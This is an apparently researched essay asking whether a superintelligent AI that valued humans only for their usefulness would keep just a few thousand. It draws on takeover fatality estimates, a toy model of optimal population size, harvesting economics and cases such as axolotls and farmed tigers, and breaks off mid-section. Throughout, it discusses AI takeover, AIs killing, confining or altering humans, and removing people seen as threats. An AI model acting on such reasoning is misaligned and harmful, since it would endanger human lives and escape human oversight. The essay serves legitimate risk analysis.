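# Whether an AI that kept humans for their usefulness would keep only a small remnant

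## What does it mean to preserve humans for their usefulness?

Instrumental preservation means keeping something in existence because it serves another of the keeper's goals, not because the keeper cares about it. Some writers argue that if people built an artificial intelligence far more capable than themselves and failed to make it care about them, it might still leave humanity alive because living humans could be useful to it. The economist James D. Miller (2023), in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, calls this humanity's best chance of survival and cautiously puts the odds of surviving at between ten and forty per cent.

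The case for keeping humans appeals to the AI's self-interest. It might discover a use for humans later, it might want a reputation for respecting the property and lives of others, or it might be under observation by something stronger, and sparing its makers would take very little of its resources. A critic can accept that some of these are reasons to keep some humans, but deny that any of them protects a population the size of today's. A few thousand three-toed sloths are enough to conserve the species. An AI that wanted humans on hand in case it found a use for them could likewise keep a few thousand, with enough genetic variety among them to stay healthy, and would have no reason to provide for eight billion. A free and well-supplied humanity might also keep growing, and the AI would then have to provide for more people or impose limits on childbearing that people would resent. If the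 critic is right, anyone now alive has almost no chance of being kept for these reasons, since a few thousand survivors out of eight billion is less than one person in a million.

### Superintelligence and indifference

A superintelligence is an AI that exceeds humans in virtually every kind of thinking. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors*, an essay that defends the instrumental case, describes artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that is better than humans at everything. Humans could not easily force terms on such a system, and it would have little need of their skills, so the proposed reasons for keeping them involve less obvious kinds of usefulness.

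*Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* sets out the usual two-part explanation of why a superintelligence might not care about people. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a superintelligence could pursue any objective, even one as trivial as making as many paperclips as possible. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different objectives will still want some of the same things along the way, above all resources. Together, these theses describe an AI that uses up what humans need to live without bearing them any ill will. Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, develops the point in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), where he quotes his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky's line that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you". The biosphere and the Sun both hold energy that an AI could use, and an AI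 that enclosed the Sun to collect its output would freeze the Earth even if it never intended to harm anyone.

People who work on these questions dispute the assumption that an AI would be completely indifferent to humans. Miller discusses the possibility that an AI trained on human writing would absorb some human attachments, and asks, as a test, whether it would sacrifice countless adorable cats for a negligible gain. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that there are many ways for an AI to end up caring a little about the civilisation that made it, and that he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would make one confident it would not. The instrumental argument is for the case where that care is missing. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* judges that an AI that held all the power, without such care or any outside inducement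 to spare people, would leave no survivors, most likely as a by-product of industrial expansion. In that case, people would survive only if they were useful to the AI.

### Use and care

A carter who keeps a horse to pull a cart preserves it instrumentally. If the horse goes lame and he feeds it for another ten years because he is fond of it and wants it to be well, he preserves it out of care. The two can look the same for years, and the difference shows when the cart no longer needs pulling.

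The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* distinguishes instrumental value, which a thing has as a means to some further end, from intrinsic value, which it has as an end in itself. One thing can have both. A teacher, for example, is useful to pupils and also matters as a person. So the claim that an AI would keep humans for their usefulness is about the AI's motive, not about what human lives are worth.

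An AI could also care about the human species without caring about individual people. Some environmental philosophers hold that a species has value over and above its individual members, and an AI that valued *Homo sapiens* in that way might be content with a few thousand healthy people. The sloth comparison applies to this kind of care as well as it does to usefulness. Protecting eight billion people would require concern for those particular people, or for human lives generally, which is more to hope for than a conservationist's wish that the species not disappear.

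Yudkowsky and Soares think usefulness alone would not secure decent treatment. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI that prizes symmetry and ask whether it would keep humans, who are symmetrical. It could probably build more symmetrical objects from the same atoms. If it specifically valued the symmetry of human bodies, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive, or engineer better ones, and would not need the rest. It would also house the results with as few resources as possible. They compare this to egg farming, where managers who mainly cared about egg counts kept hens in very unpleasant conditions because that was the cheapest way to get eggs. Pressure to treat the hens better came from people who cared about hens.

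The argument is strong when a keeper can get what it wants from a creature whatever state the creature is in, and weaker when the use depends on the creature doing well. In environmental ethics, enlightened anthropocentrists derive every duty towards nature from duties to its human inhabitants, and maintain that this is enough to justify protecting the environment in practice. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* applies similar reasoning to humans. If an AI wanted to show other powerful agents that it could be trusted, merely keeping humans alive might take too little effort to impress them, and treating humans generously would be the better signal. The essay concedes that distant observers might be unable to tell contented humans from humans altered to look contented. It also concedes that preservation of this kind could mean anything from a thriving, self-governing humanity to lives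 that people would not think worth living.

### The objection in four steps

The claim that usefulness would save only a few thousand people can be laid out as an argument.

1. The AI keeps humans only because they are useful to it. The hardest test of this is what happens when the usefulness ends, since a keeper with any care for humans would have a reason to go on.
2. A small number of humans is enough for that use. Whether this is true depends on how many humans each proposed reason for keeping them would require. The history of other species bears on it as well, because human use has reduced some to remnants and has multiplied others.
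3. Each further human costs the AI something in food, space, energy, supervision or risk. Here one has to ask how a keeper would decide how many to keep, weighing what one more individual adds against what it costs.
4. So the AI keeps the small number, in the cheapest form that is safe for it. How small depends on how few people can make up a lasting population. What "cheapest" and "safe" amount to depends on whether a keeper would gain by confining people or altering them.

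The objection depends heavily on the word "only" in its first step, because the losses in the third step look tiny. Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans. Redwood Research estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even a loss that small is a reason to stop at 9,999 humans if the AI gets nothing at all from the ten-thousandth. But the same figures suggest that an AI with even slight concern for individual people would give up very little by keeping billions of them. The objection is therefore strongest against an AI that values humans only for their usefulness, and it weakens quickly as the AI comes to care about them.

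The second step, from "useful" to "few", can be challenged in two ways. If the symmetry argument is right, a capable AI needs no humans for most purposes, because it can make something that serves better. Soares says the same of trade: an AI able to rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner has no reason to settle for the person. On that view, even the small remnant in the critic's sloth comparison is too many. But the symmetry argument also includes a keeper that wants as many humans as it can fit in, just as egg producers want many hens. So "useful" does not by itself imply "few". The critic's comparison suits uses like holding specimens in reserve, where a few thousand individuals are enough.

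Humans could threaten the AI's safety by building another superintelligence, and Soares considers this sufficient reason for an indifferent AI to get rid of them. A small group would presumably be easier to watch than eight billion people. But one commenter on his essay argued that assigning several AI overseers to each person would take few resources compared with feeding that person. If so, the risk gives the AI a reason to supervise people but much less reason to reduce their number.

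### Two terms from conservation

"A few thousand" sounds like a biologist's estimate of a minimum viable population, the smallest population that has a stated chance of lasting a stated time. Flather, Hayward and colleagues (2011) recount in *Minimum viable populations* that the biologist Mark Shaffer introduced the definition in 1981 with a 99 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, and admitted that he chose those thresholds "tentatively and arbitrarily". Most later work has used a 95 per cent chance over 50 to 100 years. Researchers usually find the number by simulation. They give a model population realistic birth and death rates, add bad years, inbreeding and the occasional catastrophe, and run the model many times, adjusting the starting size until they find the smallest population that survives in 95 runs out of 100.

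A minimum viable population can be estimated only after someone chooses the odds of survival and the time span. An AI that wanted humans available for a million years would need a larger or better-tended population than one that wanted them for a century. The minimum is also only the number needed for the population to last, which may be more or less than a given use requires. Estimates vary a good deal with species and circumstances.

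A reserve is a bounded area or habitat to which a population is restricted. The nearest official definition is that of a protected area, a category that includes nature reserves. The 2008 guidelines of the IUCN, the International Union for Conservation of Nature, define it as "a clearly defined geographical space" that people recognise, dedicate and manage for the long-term conservation of nature. The guidelines call for efficiency, meaning the smallest number and area of sites that will meet the objectives, which is very close to the reasoning the critic attributes to an AI. But they also require sites to be large enough to support viable populations and to be protected in perpetuity, so a temporary set-aside does not qualify. An AI that kept humans for their usefulness would share the interest in efficiency but might have no commitment to permanence. A nature reserve's border also mainly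 limits what outsiders may do inside it, whereas the border of the human reserve the critic describes would keep the inhabitants in.

### Few, confined, degraded

A remnant is a population that survives at a tiny fraction of its former size and range and is not allowed to recover. The word tends to bring to mind a handful of miserable people behind a fence, but being few, being miserable and being confined are separate misfortunes.

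First, a small population can still live well. The inhabitants of a village of three hundred may be free, healthy and content. If humanity shrank to a few thousand, the survivors might live well too, but the loss would include the billions of people who were dead or never born, and whatever needs a large society to sustain it. How the population shrank also matters. Mass killing and many generations of very low birth rates could leave the same number of people, but few people would regard the two as equally bad.

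Confinement limits where people may go and what they may do there, and it can apply to billions. In the discussion under his essay, Soares distinguishes human extinction from a future in which humanity is alive but "confined to the solar system, and shackled forever to a low tech level". He thinks that outcome is unlikely, but it is coherent, and the population could be as large as today's or larger. Redwood Research describes a much tighter confinement, in which an AI ruins the biosphere and keeps humans alive in a shelter. In its ranking, leaving the Earth habitable takes the most resources, keeping physical humans alive takes fewer, and keeping them only as uploads, digital emulations of their brains, might take as little as a trillionth of the AI's resources. An AI that strictly followed the fourth step of the objection might therefore keep uploads instead of a reserve.

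The remaining misfortune is a degraded condition, in which the survivors are worse off or are no longer the sort of people they were. This can happen even to a large population. Farmers keep chickens in enormous numbers, but some modern ones, bred for meat, grow breasts so large that they cannot walk. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a subtler human case in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another supplement to their book. People who protect nature might still prefer parasites that did not eat their hosts alive, and would perhaps re-engineer them if they could. An AI with a similar urge to preserve might find some human states of mind distasteful and produce a breed of humans without music or without loneliness. Such people could number in the billions and live wherever they liked. Redwood Research's estimates count a person as killed if an AI rewires them without consent into someone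 with wildly different preferences.

The three vary independently, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Factory farming gives a reason to fear confinement and degradation by an indifferent keeper, but it is if anything evidence against small numbers. The sloth comparison is about numbers, not how the sloths live. Some outcomes with none of the three would still disappoint anyone hoping for a human future. In Miller's own best case, for example, AIs that valued markets might let humans keep their property and live far better than they do now, while the AIs took most of the resources of the universe for themselves.

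## How would a keeper decide how many to keep?

The objection rests on a trade-off between the usefulness each additional human adds and the resources needed to keep them. A keeper stops adding people when the next person would use resources worth more than they add. Whether that happens at a few thousand people or several billion depends on what the people are used for, and a small model helps to show why. The model is invented for illustration, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

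Suppose the keeper chooses the number of humans, n, that makes this quantity as large as possible:

V(n) − c·n − F

V(n) is how useful n humans are over the whole time the keeper has them. The upkeep per human over the same period is c, which covers food, space and supervision, plus whatever else the keeper could have done with those resources. F is what the keeper spends once, however many humans it keeps, on things like setting up a reserve. If it keeps none, it doesn't spend F. All three are in the same unit, such as energy or anything else the keeper wants more of.

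### Usefulness that levels off

Some uses have saturating value, which means that usefulness stops growing once there are enough individuals. A research sample is like this. The first hundred people would teach an AI a great deal about human biology, and another hundred would teach it very little if it already had a million. A simple formula with this shape is

V(n) = B(1 − e^(−n/k))

Here B is the most the use could ever be worth, and k sets how quickly the usefulness levels off. A group of k people supplies about 63 per cent of B, and a group three times that size supplies 95 per cent. One more person adds roughly (B/k)·e^(−n/k). The keeper should stop when that equals c, which gives a best size of

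n* = k·ln(B/(kc))

With B = 1,000,000, k = 500 and c = 1, the first person adds about 2,000 units of benefit and the three-thousandth adds about 5. Around the 3,800th person, the added benefit only just covers that person's upkeep, so the keeper stops there. By then it has 99.95 per cent of the maximum benefit it could get from the use.

| Change to the example | Best size, n* |
|---|---|
| None (B = 1,000,000, k = 500, c = 1) | about 3,800 |
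| B ten times larger | about 4,950 |
| c ten times larger | about 2,650 |
| c a trillion times smaller | about 17,600 |
| k twice as large | about 6,900 |
| k ten times as large | about 26,500 |

Making the use ten times more valuable adds only about 1,150 people, because the number kept depends on the logarithm of B. Reducing upkeep has a similarly small effect. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) argues that the cost of keeping humans well would probably be negligible for a sufficiently advanced AI. Even if so, upkeep in this example could fall to a trillionth of its old level and the keeper would still want fewer than 18,000 people. The result depends most on k, so the critic's comparison with sloths amounts to a claim that k is small. If B grew in step with k, k would have to be about a billion before the keeper wanted to keep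 everyone now alive.

The fixed cost F does not affect the best size, but it can rule out keeping anyone. In the first row of the table, the keeper's net gain is about 995,700 units before subtracting F, so it keeps nobody if F is larger than that. It also keeps nobody if B is less than k times c, because then even the first person is a net loss.

When upkeep takes very few resources, though, the keeper has hardly any reason to insist on the small number. At a trillionth of a unit each, eight billion people would need 0.008 units, compared with a use worth a million. A keeper that followed the formula exactly would still stop at 17,600, but almost any consideration left out of the formula could change its mind.

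### Usefulness that grows with numbers

Labour has scaling value, meaning that each further individual adds to the total. In the simplest case, everyone adds the same amount, b, so V = b·n and the keeper's gain is (b − c)·n − F. If b is greater than c, the keeper wants as many people as it has room for, provided that together they cover the fixed cost, F. Otherwise it wants none. No number in between is best, so a small change in b or c can change the answer from billions to zero.

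For ordinary work, b would probably fall short of c. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* points out that robots would do physical labour more cheaply and reliably than enslaved humans, and that a superintelligence would not need forced mental work. The upkeep, c, can also rise above b while people stay as productive as they were. In one scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), farming becomes less profitable than covering the same land with solar panels and other infrastructure for machines. The machines' economy abandons agriculture region by region, and within a few years of this most of the remaining humans have starved or died of other side effects.

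An AI is more likely to keep many humans if it lives off what they make instead of employing them, since people who feed themselves use few of its resources. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) analyses an AI that is misaligned, acquisitive and stronger than humanity. In one of its cases, the AI takes part of what humans produce. Humans can push back by threatening to produce only enough to live on, which would leave nothing worth stealing. A patient AI then does better by paying for the goods in advance. But the less productive humans are, the less there is to take, and an AI whose machines made better versions of everything would have no use for human goods.

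### Danger and the smallest lasting population

A keeper might also worry that humans would build a rival AI or sabotage the keeper's work. If every person adds the same amount of danger, the keeper can count it as extra upkeep. In the first example, adding a danger of 99 units per person to the 1 unit of upkeep lowers the best size from 3,800 to about 1,500. If guards worked, and guarding a person took as many resources as keeping them, upkeep would double and the best size would fall only to about 3,450.

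Danger may not grow so evenly with the number of people. Soares, who worries that humans would build a second superintelligence, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that taking people apart would be easier than monitoring them while they tried to evade the monitors. But a few thousand people without chip factories could hardly build a superintelligence. If the danger comes only with a large industrial society, the keeper could avoid it by holding the population below that size or denying it the industry. If a handful of clever people would be dangerous enough, the danger is part of the fixed cost of keeping anyone, and the sensible choice may be to keep nobody.

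The best size can also be smaller than the minimum viable population. Suppose a group needs 3,000 people to last, but the danger makes 1,500 the ideal number for the keeper. Before fixed costs, keeping 1,500 people would gain it about 800,000 units, and keeping 3,000 would gain it about 697,500. It would therefore keep 3,000, unless the fixed cost exceeded the smaller gain. A keeper that needed humans for only a century or so might instead keep 1,500 and let them dwindle.

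### Harvesting a population

Some keepers take individuals from a population that replaces its losses. What matters to them is how fast it grows. Biologists often describe growth with the logistic equation, in which a population of N individuals grows each year by

r·N·(1 − N/K)

K is the natural ceiling, the largest number the environment can support, and r is the growth rate when there is plenty of room. A small population grows slowly because it has few parents, and a crowded one grows slowly because it is short of food and space. Growth peaks at half the ceiling. If K is 100,000 and r is 10 per cent, a population of 50,000 grows by 2,500 a year, and a harvester can take that many every year indefinitely. At 10,000 or 90,000, it could take only 900. Fisheries scientists call the peak the maximum sustainable yield. A keeper that wanted the largest steady harvest would cut a full population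 by half, leaving far more than a small remnant.

An owner out for profit may keep none at all. The mathematician Colin Clark (1973) showed in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* that killing off a slow-growing stock can earn more than harvesting it for ever, even for a sole owner with no competitors. The journalist Jeremy Cherfas, who once covered the International Whaling Commission, explains why whalers would destroy their own livelihood: "money in the bank grows faster than whales in the sea".

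The arithmetic is simplest if catching an animal costs nothing. The owner then keeps the stock at the size where one more animal would raise yearly growth by δ animals, where δ is the interest rate. For a logistic population, that size is (K/2)(1 − δ/r). With r at 10 per cent and interest at 5 per cent, the best stock is 25,000, half the stock that gives the largest yield, and it falls to zero once interest reaches 10 per cent.

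Clark gave a stricter condition for extinction in another 1973 article, quoted in Struben's *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources*. The discount rate, the rate at which the owner marks down future income, must be more than twice the population's maximum reproductive rate. The factor of two allows for the cost of hunting. Scarce animals are harder to find, which gives the owner a reason to leave more of them alive. A discount rate above that threshold outweighs this reason as long as even the last animal sells for more than it costs to catch.

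That last condition often fails. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, showed that if the cost of each catch rises without limit as the stock shrinks, a profit-seeking owner stops while some animals are left, however slowly they breed. The cost rises this way for fish scattered over an ocean, but it may not for schooling fish such as the Peruvian anchovy, because the last catch can be nearly as easy as the first.

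The starting size of the stock matters too. Cropper, Lee and Pannu (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, dropped the assumption that benefits rise in proportion to the harvest, and found that a high interest rate then makes extinction the best choice only for stocks that start small. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, added that a stock just above its minimum viable population is in danger even at a low discount rate, if the owner can still profit from hunting below that minimum. Such a stock recovers so slowly that the owner gains too little by waiting.

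Humans would do badly on Clark's test of growth. Their numbers rarely rise by more than three or four per cent a year, and an AI could expect a far better return elsewhere during an industrial boom. It would probably also have little trouble finding the last of them. But a whaler can sell a carcass, and it is hard to see what an AI would gain from a dead human. Soares recalled, without having checked the figure for years, that burning everything alive on a square metre of land releases about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. If so, an AI would have more to gain from the land than from the people on it.

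Humanity also starts as a very large stock, which is safer in these models. A few thousand survivors would be a small stock near its minimum, the kind Cropper found most at risk.

### The people who already exist

The model so far assumes that a keeper starts with no humans and decides how many to create. But more than eight billion are already alive, and they support themselves without help from an AI. To get down to a few thousand, the keeper would have to remove nearly all of them.

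Let m be what the AI loses by removing one person, including the effort, the risk of a fight and the loss of any cooperation. For people who feed themselves, c is mostly what the AI could have made from the land and sunlight they use. If people's usefulness to the AI levels off at a few thousand, removing each person beyond that gains it c and loses it m. When m is greater than c, the keeper does best to leave all eight billion alone. When m is smaller, it does best to remove people until n falls to k·ln(B/(k(c − m))). With the numbers from the first example, about 4,950 people remain if m is 0.9 units, and everybody remains if m is 1.1. As long as c and m are the same for each person, no number in between is ever the best choice.

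Some people would probably be harder to remove than others. An article in *Scientific American* notes that a pathogen which killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, about two hundred times as many as the keeper in the example wants. The survivors would be spread out like Sinn's fish, and an AI of moderate ability might not think it worth hunting down the ones it didn't want. A superintelligence would find this easier. It could also prevent births and wait, which would take little effort but would delay most of the resource savings for decades.

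The number of people kept could depend on whether leaving them alone would take more resources than removing them. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* notes that even selfish humans set aside vast tracts of land for conservation, and argues that a superintelligence is unlikely to see humans as a threat to its resources. Soares uses a stricter test. He argues that an indifferent AI will take the biosphere if it holds more energy than the AI would need to collect it, even if there is a richer source elsewhere, because the AI can take both. Soares's test is the right one for a keeper that doesn't care about humans at all, however much energy it has elsewhere.

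Removing people may take no effort, because the AI's industry might kill them unless it takes steps to prevent that. In that case, the size of the existing population protects nobody, since the AI has to spend resources on saving people instead of on removing them. How many survive then depends on how it saves them. Keeping the Earth habitable takes the same resources for eight billion people as for a thousand, whereas a shelter needs more for each person inside. In the discussion under his Redwood Research notes on AI takeover, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that sparing the Earth would delay an AI's expansion by less than three years, and probably by less than one, while sheltering people would delay it by a month or less. An AI that wanted 3,800 people for their usefulness would choose a shelter and have no reason to make room in it for anyone else. But if it left the Earth habitable for some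 other reason, the rest of humanity would survive too.

### How many people an AI takeover might kill

Greenblatt gives rough estimates for these possibilities in a 2025 analysis for Redwood Research, which he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He considers a takeover in which AIs acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. If that happened, he expects about half of the people then alive would die, and he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent.

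He sees conflict as the first of three main ways for people to die, since killing large numbers may help an AI win power or hold on to it. If industrial expansion has not already caused extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of people, with a 5 per cent chance that it kills everyone. The takeover could also kill almost nobody, because an AI might need human allies for a while.

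Industrial expansion is the largest item in his estimate. He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, either because they cared a little or because other powerful agents would reward them for it. He expects a slight motive to fail about a fifth of the time, for instance because the AI was in a great hurry or never got round to such a low priority. After allowing for stronger motives and for AIs that do not want to expand quickly, he puts the chance that expansion kills a high fraction of people at 25 per cent, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone. That leaves about 10 per cent for cases in which expansion kills a great many people but not all, and only some of those cases would leave a small remnant.

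The AIs might also want to kill people, or to alter them so drastically that it amounts to killing them. Greenblatt gives this an 8 per cent chance of causing many deaths and a 4 per cent chance of causing extinction. In the later discussion he was somewhat more pessimistic, putting the chance that rapid expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something comparably bad to them, at perhaps 35 per cent, and the chance of something effectively like extinction at perhaps 25 per cent. He added that much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

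Several readers thought Greenblatt had underrated conflict. One argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would have to fear missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and that an engineered virus would remove all those worries at once. Greenblatt replied that human coups are surprisingly bloodless, even in countries that live off minerals and need few citizens. Another reader answered that the rulers of such countries still have to sell the minerals, and mass murder brings sanctions, whereas an AI taking over the world would not need to trade with anyone. That seems right for an AI with working robots and factories, but one that still relied on human workers would be in much the same position as human coup plotters.

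Christiano, replying to *But why would the AI kill us?*, thought the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover was a struggle among the AIs. AIs as a group gain almost nothing by expanding a few days sooner, but one AI that gets a few days ahead of its rivals can end up with a much larger share. Every competitor would therefore have a reason to cut the resources it uses to keep humans alive, since an amount that would be trivial for an AI ruling alone could be ruinous for one with rivals.

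A different reply, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, is that the middle of Greenblatt's range is unlikely. Levin considers killing about half of humanity a "narrow target". He argues that people would fight rather than let the oceans boil, and that either they would stop the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. He compares this with fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board and only a few of which kill an intermediate share. He gives a 29 per cent chance to extinction or a tiny fraction of people kept in zoo-like conditions, 63 per cent to AI killing fewer than one person in a hundred, and 8 per cent to everything in between. Those figures include futures without a takeover. Given a takeover, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die. The airliner analogy is loose, as Levin grants, but the keeper's model also favours extremes, because a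 keeper that gains by removing one surplus person usually gains by removing the next. Levin's figures do not show how likely a remnant is, since he counts it together with extinction.

Greenblatt argues that sparing humanity would take so few resources that a very small motive would be enough. The objection most relevant to usefulness came from a commenter under the Redwood Research notes, who pointed out that a billionth of the reachable universe might be a whole galaxy. The commenter added that someone who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending one per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Greenblatt answered that by caring slightly he meant being willing to give up a small share of whatever the AI owned, and that people often care about things in this way. His answer is reasonable for an AI that did care about humans, but an AI that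 kept them only for their usefulness would be like the shopper. It would devote a galaxy to humans only if no other use of the galaxy was worth more to it.

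## When has human use of a species left only a remnant?

The sloth comparison is based on how people treat the species they keep. If people are usually content with a small number of a species they find useful, an AI might be too. Bees, axolotls, tigers and wolves are test cases for this premise, because some populations of each have shrunk to remnants while people decided how many to keep or made no decision at all. The cases differ in why the numbers fell and in whether human use of the animals contributed much to the decline.

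### Wild bees on farms

Kleijn, Winfree and colleagues (2015), in *Delivery of crop pollination services is an insufficient argument*, pooled 90 studies of 1,394 crop fields on five continents and estimated that wild bees add an average of $3,251 per hectare to the value of insect-pollinated crops, about as much as managed honeybees do. Conservationists often cite services like this as a reason to protect wildlife, and Kleijn and colleagues asked how much wildlife this reason covers.

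A few species make most of the wild bee visits to crops. The researchers recorded 73,649 wild bees of 785 species on crop flowers, about one in eight of the species known from the countries and states they studied. Most of those species appeared rarely. Only 2 per cent of the known species made 5 per cent or more of the visits in at least one study, but together they made almost 80 per cent of all visits. In the four of these countries that have official lists of threatened bees, an average of 44 per cent of bee species are listed. Those species made up only 0.3 per cent of the individual bees on crops there, so farmers would lose few crop visitors if all of them disappeared.

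The useful species also cope well with farming. They made up about 92 per cent of the bees on crops in landscapes with almost no semi-natural habitat, such as hedgerows or old meadows, compared with 40 per cent where such habitat covered half the land. Their numbers were about the same in both kinds of landscape, but other bees became scarcer as the habitat disappeared. Farmers can increase the numbers of the useful species with simple measures like planting wildflowers or leaving grass strips at field edges. Across the studies that tested it, this sort of management roughly tripled their numbers. It is unlikely to help threatened bees, which often no longer live close enough to move in.

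People might still protect the rare species for their option value, which is the value of keeping them in case they become useful later. A bee that does little today could become important if the climate or the crops changed. Kleijn and colleagues accept this for some species, but point out that many bees cannot raise their young on crop plants and so would not help, whatever happened to the other species. However, they also note that many species now under threat pollinated crops when farming was less intensive. They do not know whether the dominant species could do all the pollination alone, and earlier research found that a single field often yields more when a greater variety of bees visits it.

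These figures show which species are protected by being useful, but not how many individuals a farmer needs. Within that limit, they count against the critic. The useful bees are the common ones, and farmers who manage land for pollination try to increase their numbers. The bees reduced to remnants are mostly ones that farmers can do without, and they declined because farming took their habitat. Humans could dwindle like the rare bees if machines already did anything an AI wanted done. That is a serious danger, but it comes from being useless, so it doesn't support the idea that an AI with a use for humans would want only a few.

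### The axolotl

The axolotl fits the critic's picture better. This salamander lives wild only in Xochimilco, a district of canals and farmed islands in the south of Mexico City. In 1864 a shipment of 34 live axolotls reached Europe. Rozenblit and Gollisch (2020), in *What the salamander eye has been telling the vision scientist's brain*, report that six of them went to the natural history museum in Paris, where they bred so successfully that their offspring soon spread to other institutions. Most laboratory axolotls today are related to those six. Torres-Sánchez (2020), in *Variation under domestication in animal models*, traces most laboratory populations to all 34 animals instead. On either account, nearly all the axolotls now in laboratories and aquariums around the world descend from at most a few dozen founders.

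Researchers wanted axolotls because their unusually large cells are easy to study and record from, and their nerve tissue stands up well to handling. Biologists also use them to study ageing, embryo development and organ regrowth. An axolotl can breed without ever changing into a land-dwelling adult, so a keeper needs only a tank, which has helped make it a popular pet as well.

Meanwhile the wild population collapsed. Researchers estimated about 6,000 axolotls per square kilometre in 1998 and 36 in 2014. *Ultrasound description of the coelomic cavity of the axolotl (Ambystoma mexicanum)* (Vieu, Le Poul and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of between 50 and 1,000 animals for the whole wild population. The latest census began in 2024, led by the ecologist Luis Zambrano of the National Autonomous University of Mexico. *Axolotls are on the brink. Can we bring them back?* (McCoy, 2025) describes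 a survey of 115 sites in which nets caught no axolotls, although water samples contained their DNA. *Gotovo izumro aksolotl krasi ulice Mexico Cityja* (Kvorka, 2026) reports that the researchers still had not caught one in June 2026, and that the university planned to publish its full results by the end of that summer.

Most of the original lake dried out long ago as Mexico City grew over it. The canals that remain receive poorly treated sewage and farm pesticides, and people have introduced carp and tilapia, which eat axolotls and compete with them for food. Some owners have turned their farm islands into football pitches. Neither McCoy nor Kvorka lists collecting for laboratories or the pet trade among the causes. As far as these accounts show, human use of axolotls did not cause their decline in the canals, but it also did not give anyone a strong reason to look after the canals, because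 a laboratory that wants more axolotls can breed them or order them from a supplier.

The axolotl's fame has not clearly helped it. Mexico City covered its streets and trains with images of axolotls before the 2026 football World Cup, but such images serve a tourist campaign equally well whether or not any axolotls live in the canals. La Nación's *El animal símbolo de México gana fama mundial, pero pierde su hogar* found that the city had spent about 182 million pesos on Xochimilco's boat landings for the tournament, but found no public evidence of money set aside for the species. El Imparcial's *O mienten o desinforman* (2026) reports that the city's head of government, Clara Brugada, rejected the charge that there was no long-term plan and responded with a list of measures and promised works.

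The captive animals have also changed. Wild axolotls sometimes turn into land-dwelling adults when they need to, but laboratory axolotls stay in their larval form unless someone gives them hormones, probably because breeders selected for this trait. One of the first captive males was white, which is extremely rare in the wild, and white axolotls are now common in laboratories. In 1962 a breeder who wanted albinos crossed a white axolotl with an albino tiger salamander, a related species. Rozenblit and Gollisch report that most axolotls at the University of Kentucky, an important supplier to researchers, now carry about 6 per cent tiger salamander DNA.

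A stock with so few founders might be badly inbred. Torres-Sánchez examined gene sequences from 146 samples and found that the animals within many research projects were closely related, but that there was more genetic variety than the stock's history would suggest. Crosses between colonies, and with the tiger salamander, may explain the variety. Some samples also mixed tissue from several animals, which would make the variety look greater than it was. The one wild-caught animal in the data carried 25,825 genetic variants found in none of the others, nearly 6 per cent of all the variants compared. Captive axolotls have plausibly lost many of these, and a single wild animal can reveal only part of what they have lost.

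Captive stock might still restore the wild population. Ramos, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Movement ecology of captive-bred axolotls in restored and artificial wetlands*, fitted 18 captive-bred axolotls with radio transmitters. They released eight into an artificial pond in October 2017 and ten into a restored canal in Xochimilco in March 2018. All 18 survived the monitoring, which lasted about six weeks at each site, and the ones the team recaptured had gained weight. Birds ate two of the Xochimilco animals after the study ended. Cabello (2026), in *Con granja de ajolotes, la UAM inicia proyecto para crear santuario*, reports that scientists at another Mexican university are now rearing 800 axolotls for release into a Xochimilco lake.

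Released animals will need somewhere clean to live. Zambrano's group and local farmers have built refuges, narrow canals with plant filters that clean the water and keep out the introduced fish. In Science Friday's *Inside The Race To Save Wild Axolotls* (2025), the researchers said they first found axolotl DNA only inside the refuges, and later also at two places outside them. People built the refuges because they care about the animal and about Xochimilco, not because laboratories need axolotls.

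This history supports part of the objection. A keeper can take a few animals, meet its needs from their descendants for 160 years and lose almost nothing it wants when the original population collapses. The descendants may also differ noticeably from their wild relatives. But the captive axolotl population grew beyond a few thousand because more and more laboratories and pet owners wanted their own. One laboratory's need levels off quickly, like the research sample in the keeper's model. A single AI that wanted humans for research would be more like one laboratory with one colony.

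### Farmed tigers

Asia probably has more tigers in captivity than in the wild. Farms and similar businesses in China, Laos, Thailand and Vietnam hold roughly 8,000 by common estimates, while perhaps 4,000 to 5,500 live in the wild. People pay to see the captive tigers and, often illegally, to buy their skins, teeth and bones. Some buyers use the bones in traditional medicine or steep them in wine.

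Unlike in the axolotl's case, human use helped destroy the wild tiger population. Hunters killed tigers for the same products that farms could supply, and tigers also lost much of their forest and prey. A poacher has little reason to spare a tiger, because he has no claim on its cubs and the next poacher may take it. A farmer owns the cubs and can profit from breeding more. Demand for tiger products can therefore increase the number of farmed tigers while reducing the number of wild ones.

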